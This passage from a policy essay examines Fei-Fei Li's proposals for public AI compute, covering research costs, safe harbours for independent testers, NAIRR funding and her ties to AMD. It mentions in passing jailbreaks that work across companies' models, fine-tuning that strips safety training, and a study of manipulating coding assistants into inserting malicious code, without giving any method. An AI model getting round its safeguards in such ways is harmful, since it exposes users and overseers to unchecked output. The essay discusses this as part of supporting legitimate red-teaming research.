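The table below gives rough estimates. The first two rows assume that the developer charges $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), and that a question uses 2,000 tokens and a long task uses a million. Most of the other rows assume $2 per GPU-hour, about the 2024 price of a reserved A100. The fine-tuning row uses the upper estimate of $65 for one s1 training run, and the last row uses Klyman and colleagues' figure for Gemini Ultra.

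| Kind of study | Example | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model through its interface | 10,000 short questions | $500 |
| Querying a model through its interface | 1,000 long tasks | $25,000 |
| Examining an open-weight model | Four A100s for a month | $6,000 |
| Examining an open-weight model | 16 A100s for a month, for a very large model | $23,000 |
| Studying how training shapes behaviour | Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model in 50 ways | $3,000 |
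| Studying how training shapes behaviour | Pre-training a one-billion-parameter model in 50 ways | $170,000 |
| Studying how training shapes behaviour | Pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model in 50 ways | $1.6 million |
| Studying how training shapes behaviour | Training one frontier model in 2023 | Almost $200 million |

Finding flaws in a released model takes ingenuity and a user account much more than a supercomputer. Most research groups can afford to query a model, and the researchers' wages would often cost more than the computing. Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outside researchers found in models after their release. Some discovered weaknesses in a model's handling of less common languages. Others showed that customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

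Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so researchers can examine its internals as well as prompt it. Four good chips are enough for a medium-sized model, and academics typically have one to eight. What they learn can also be relevant to closed models. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, often works on several companies' models. But researchers can't assume that an open model and a closed one that behave alike do so for the same reasons.

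Compute matters most when researchers study how training produces a behaviour. A team might suspect, for example, that a certain kind of text makes models deceptive. To test this, it would train otherwise identical models with and without that text and repeat the experiment several times. This is affordable with fine-tuning but quickly becomes too expensive with pre-training. The seven Hoffman-Yee teams will receive an average of $500,000 each, so training 50 versions of the smallest model would cost about a third of one team's grant, and training 50 versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost more than three times the grant. Even then, the team would not know whether its findings applied to a frontier model hundreds of times larger.

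Li is right that universities need far more compute to explain where a model's behaviour comes from. But she overstates the case when she says they also need it for benchmarks and public advice, because they can already afford much of that work.

### Permission to test

Money for GPUs does not help researchers test a company's model if the company has closed their accounts. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and researchers also feared lawsuits. In response, some chose safer topics or shared their findings only with close contacts.

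Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and technical "safe harbour" for people who test a company's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company would promise not to take legal action against them and would protect their accounts from suspension. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, it could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve the accounts, or it could give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Approving accounts would give universities an important role that requires almost no computing power.

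In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such a safe harbour. OpenAI had already responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing protection to "academic model safety research", according to a companion article, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*. The AI company Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025 *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, from Stanford HAI, the institute that Li founded, said that a safe harbour "should be a top priority for policymakers".

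The California report followed that June. It endorsed legal protection for third-party testers, like the protection that already exists for people who look for computer security flaws, but did not argue for or against any particular bill. It said that most major models were available to the public in some form and that "the key challenge" was whether evaluators had permission to test them. It also called for a system to warn everyone a flaw might affect, including other developers and the companies that build products on the model. It recommended protecting whistleblowers too, since employees may know about dangers that no outside test would reveal.

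The California report does not independently confirm what Longpre and colleagues found, because it relies partly on their work, and Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang contributed to both. But Li co-led the report with two others, which makes its conclusion awkward for anyone who thinks evaluation is mainly a compute problem.

Researchers still face different rules at different AI companies. Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. They found that the restrictions varied widely in strictness and specificity, and created particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology. HackerOne, which helps companies work with people who find security flaws, has written a promise for companies to adopt, but it covers only the adopting company's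 own systems. A researcher who tests one company's chatbot built on another's model may therefore need permission from both.

A safe harbour would also not give researchers all the access they need. Longpre and colleagues say that rigorous testing often requires the probabilities behind a model's choice of words, a copy of the model from before its safety training, and a version that does not change during the study. Owners of closed models rarely provide these. The British institute's agreements with developers can give it more access than an ordinary customer gets. Universities would need similar agreements to do comparable work, and Li's proposals for public compute would not by themselves oblige any company to offer them.

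## The public investment she asks for and what has been built

Li has asked the US government for money since 2019, in amounts that have varied a good deal. In October 2019, she and Etchemendy proposed in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI* that the government spend at least $120 billion on AI over ten years. Each year, $7 billion would go to research, $3 billion to education and $2 billion to support for entrepreneurs. They included the National Research Cloud in the research budget but gave no separate figure for it.

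In March 2020, the pair made a separate case for the cloud in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They wanted it to give academics affordable computing, expert help and secure access to large government datasets, such as health records from Medicare and the Veterans Administration. Unfortunately, the data part of the plan has had less attention than the computing part, even though only the government can offer those records. Presidents and provosts of 22 universities were to send a joint letter of support to the President and Congress, but the organisers held it back when the pandemic began.

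In her essay for *The Batch*, Li priced the cloud at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years. The range is so wide that she was probably indicating a level of ambition rather than costing a specific design.

### Moonshots and a CERN for AI

On 20 June 2023, Li and other AI specialists met President Biden in San Francisco. She and her colleague Rob Reich told him that the government should invest in AI as it had in NASA, according to their account for Stanford HAI (2023). In her own summary, *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden's AI Meeting*, Li also calls for "national labs similar to CERN inside of the US". At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, many countries share machines that none of them would build alone.

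Li and Reich also complained that Britain's proposed public research cloud was five times the size of the American one, but they gave no figures. The American plan then called for $2.6 billion, and Britain had promised far less than $13 billion, so they were presumably adjusting for the size of the two countries.

That September she took the same message to a Senate committee that was studying how the government buys AI. Li (2023), in *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, argued that a government without trained people can neither regulate AI well nor choose sensibly between vendors. She asked for a "coordinated moonshot effort" that would include shared computing for academics and national laboratories working on the hardest problems, but she named no sum. She also mistakenly told the senators that only three of 32 significant industry breakthroughs in 2022 came from academia.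 In June she had correctly reported that industry produced 32 significant models that year and academia produced another three.

The December 2024 brief by Klyman and colleagues made three recommendations:

1. Governments should put much more money into academic AI research.
2. Universities should adopt "team science", in which large groups from several disciplines share compute and data.
3. Governments should back a new generation of academic institutions, in the tradition of RAND and the Los Alamos laboratory, to create a "public option" for safe and trustworthy AI.

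The second recommendation costs the least public money but may be the hardest to carry out, because professors would have to stop running their laboratories like small independent firms. The brief's models for this include CERN and Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program predicts protein structures. A company is a slightly awkward example of what universities could do, though AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that publicly funded scientists had spent decades collecting.

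Li spoke to the UN Security Council the same month the brief was published. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*, Li (2024) proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute, a network of research hubs that would pool countries' resources and set norms for responsible development. Again she gave no budget, and she did not say which countries would join or who would decide what the institute worked on.

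Li asks for both a cloud and a CERN but has not said how she would split a limited budget between them. A cloud divides compute among many projects that professors choose for themselves, while a CERN concentrates it on a few projects that are too large for any one university and that somebody has to choose.

### The task force's plan

The cloud proposal went furthest. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress created a task force to plan it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American academic science, co-chaired the task force with the White House science office. According to NSF, the group had equal representation from government, academia and private organisations, and held 11 public meetings. Li was a member in 2021 and 2022.

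The White House published the final plan in January 2023, under the name National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) and MeriTalk's *AI Task Force Asks Congress for $2.6B to Stand Up R&D Hub* both put its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. FedScoop reported the two main parts: $750 million every two years to keep the computing and other resources up to date, and $55 million to $65 million a year for operations. These total $2.58 billion to $2.64 billion over six years.

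The plan works out at about $430 million a year, less than half of Li's minimum. Li sat on the body that recommended it and has supported it ever since.

### What NAIRR gives people

NSF started a two-year pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. Researchers, teachers, students, start-ups and small businesses in the United States can use it, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)* describes a narrower group of intended users, academic and non-profit researchers. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors provide users with datasets, software, models, training and time on advanced computers.

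In its first two years the pilot supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. By September 2026 it had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center. NSF counts more than 800 research projects over roughly the same period. These totals show demand for the service but not how much compute each team got, which matters more for Li's argument.

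Some of the projects are close to the work Li has in mind when she says universities should help the public understand AI. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output still looked normal, and found a new kind of security risk. Northeastern University is using NAIRR for a service that will let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Researchers at Cornell built a simulated environment in which AI systems tie and untie knots, and found that the systems performed worse as the knots became more complex.

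Other projects apply AI to fields such as agriculture and medicine. One trains a model on 134 million pairs of images and descriptions to recognise crop pests, and another helps doctors plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. These projects are useful but do little to support independent scrutiny of companies' models, so only part of NAIRR's budget should count as funding for that scrutiny.

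### The CREATE AI Act

Congress has still not passed a law establishing NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act, which would do so, was first introduced in both houses in the summer of 2023, and Li endorsed it in her Senate testimony that September. Committees in both chambers approved it in 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but it did not become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new House version in March 2025. A Senate version followed on 29 April 2026, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

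The House Science Committee approved the House bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June 2026. That vote is the latest action listed in LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025), and there is no sign that the full House has voted since. Hardly anyone in Congress seems to oppose the bill, but other business has come ahead of it for three years.

The pilot has continued without the proposed law. President Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind NAIRR, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still running. It was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making NAIRR a permanent part of its research infrastructure, according to Government Executive (2026). That permanence is the agency's intention, which a later administration could reverse more easily than a law. Even under the proposed law, NAIRR would depend on the money Congress votes each year.

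### The operations centre

In September 2026 NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. They will build a single national website for NAIRR, coordinate the organisations that supply resources, and train and support users. Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years, which appears to be the maximum NSF offered, based on Boston University's copy of the call for proposals.

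The award pays for staff and services but not for research or new machines, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call on a grants website. This limits any comparison between the $7 million a year and the billions Li asks for.

| Proposal or programme | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Etchemendy's research budget, 2019 | $70 billion over 10 years | $7 billion |
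| Li's National Research Cloud, 2021 | $10 billion to $100 billion over 10 years | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Task force's plan for NAIRR, 2023 | $2.6 billion over 6 years | About $430 million |
| Operations within that plan | $330 million to $390 million over 6 years | $55 million to $65 million |
| NAIRR Operations Center, 2026 | $35 million over 5 years | $7 million |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows. The centre will get roughly an eighth of what the task force thought operations would cost. The $7 million is less than 1% of Li's minimum for the whole cloud, but that comparison leaves out the computers that federal agencies already run and the compute that companies donate.

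In August 2026, NSF also launched a $100 million programme that will begin with ten state and regional computing hubs, as Bennet reported in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026). Even if NSF spent the full $100 million in one year, the hubs and the operations centre together would come to about a quarter of the task force's annual figure.

### What the money could train

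One donor to the NAIRR pilot, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised a million hours on H100 GPUs, according to NSF. At $2 an hour, the 2024 rental price of an older chip, those hours are worth $2 million, or about 1% of the cost of the compute Google used for Gemini Ultra. Shared equally among 900 teams, they would give each about 1,100 hours, enough to run 16 H100s for three days. A team could use that to fine-tune a model like s1 more than 100 times, but not to pre-train a large model.

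The task force's plan would have changed much more. It set aside $375 million a year for computing and other resources. If NSF spent all of this on GPU time, it could pay for nearly two training runs on the scale of Gemini Ultra each year. Divided among 900 teams, the money would give each about $417,000, enough at $2 per GPU-hour to pre-train a 6.9-billion-parameter model a dozen times, changing one variable each time.

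Li's proposed funding range would have covered both uses at first. When she proposed it, the $1 billion minimum would have paid for at least 100 training runs at her cost estimate for GPT-3, but by 2023 it would have paid for only about five of Gemini Ultra. Frontier models have presumably become more expensive since then, and she does not appear to have updated the range.

### Can public money close the gap?

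No plausible sum will let universities match the companies, and Li's own brief comes close to saying so. Klyman and colleagues cite a federal commission's call for $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI, which is more than three times Li's maximum for the cloud. They note that even this would be less than 10% of what industry invests. They conclude that governments need "more ambitious funding models", but a finance minister could as easily conclude from the same figures that trying to compete is not worthwhile.

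The better reply is that public compute can be worth having even if it doesn't match industry's. Li said in 2026 that keeping pace was not the aim. The first $100,000 of compute may let a laboratory run an experiment it could not otherwise attempt, while the same amount would make no visible difference to Google. On this view, a government should fund compute until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere in science, regardless of what companies spend.

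This reply works well for the research cloud but less well for a CERN for AI, at least if the purpose is to build frontier models. CERN has no commercial rival trying to build a bigger collider, but a public AI laboratory would have several rivals, and its best model might be obsolete within a year. Such a laboratory would make more sense if it ran large experiments that companies have no reason to run or publish. Li's call for national laboratories to work on "the hardest problems" is compatible with that version, though she has never explicitly proposed it.

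### Paying the companies to solve the problem

A research cloud may also enrich the companies whose dominance it is supposed to offset. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, raised this objection in 2021. If the government rents computing for academics from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, those companies gain revenue, and researchers train on their systems.

The companies apparently didn't see the idea as a threat. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, all backed the 2020 bill to plan the cloud, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). FedScoop lists two technology trade groups among the backers of the CREATE AI Act. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in the NAIRR pilot. It is odd that firms that benefit from concentration so widely support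 a remedy for it, but this doesn't prove that the scheme is bad, since companies also hire the students it trains.

Li contributed as an outside participant to Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), the blueprint for the cloud. It recommended subsidised access to commercial clouds alongside publicly owned machines, which Route Fifty's *Driving AI innovation through a National Research Cloud* (2021) calls a dual investment strategy. The 2024 brief similarly says that discounted compute cannot make up for a lack of in-house compute.

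Ownership is the right answer, but a partial one. A university consortium with its own cluster can set its own rules, and no supplier can withdraw the machines if it dislikes a study. NAIRR already relies partly on such machines, including the DeltaAI cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, and the Texas centre is to provide more. Donated compute costs taxpayers little, but it is the weaker part of the arrangement because it would be a poor foundation for research into the donors' products. Public ownership, however, only shifts the dependence to the companies that sell the government its chips.

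### Opposition to SB 1047

In August 2024, Li wrote in Fortune against SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster much like the one she wanted from the federal government.

She argued that the bill would hurt academic research because developers who feared liability would be less willing to release their models openly. The bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train, far more than any university could afford, so the harm would have been indirect. Her worry was still reasonable, because much academic work begins with a company's open model, as s1 did. Her opposition suggests that she valued continued access to open models more than a promised state cluster, which would have needed separate funding anyway. Governor Newsom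 vetoed the bill that September.

### World Labs and AMD

Li now has a financial reason to want governments to buy chips. She has worked for AMD, which sells them, since it bought World Labs for about $8.2 billion. A national research cloud on the scale she proposed would be a very large customer.

Her connection with chip companies began before the sale. AMD had invested in World Labs twice, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs*. Nvidia joined AMD in the start-up's $1 billion funding round, which AMD's lawyers, Latham & Watkins (2026), described that April. She also had a commercial interest in AI when she met Biden in 2023. She was then a scientific partner at Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and that published her account of the meeting.

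She proposed the National Research Cloud seven years before the sale, so AMD cannot have given her the idea. The conflict of interest matters more for what she says from now on. She tends to treat compute as the main obstacle, and she has less reason to correct this now that her employer profits from it. Policymakers should take her advice on whether universities need help, but also consult others on how much of that help should be chips.

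Lisa Su went beyond agreement and said that AMD should reserve some of its compute for universities. This would cost the company money and help researchers who cannot wait for Congress. It could also bring AMD future customers, since most academics now learn on Nvidia's chips. But it would leave universities relying on one more company's goodwill.
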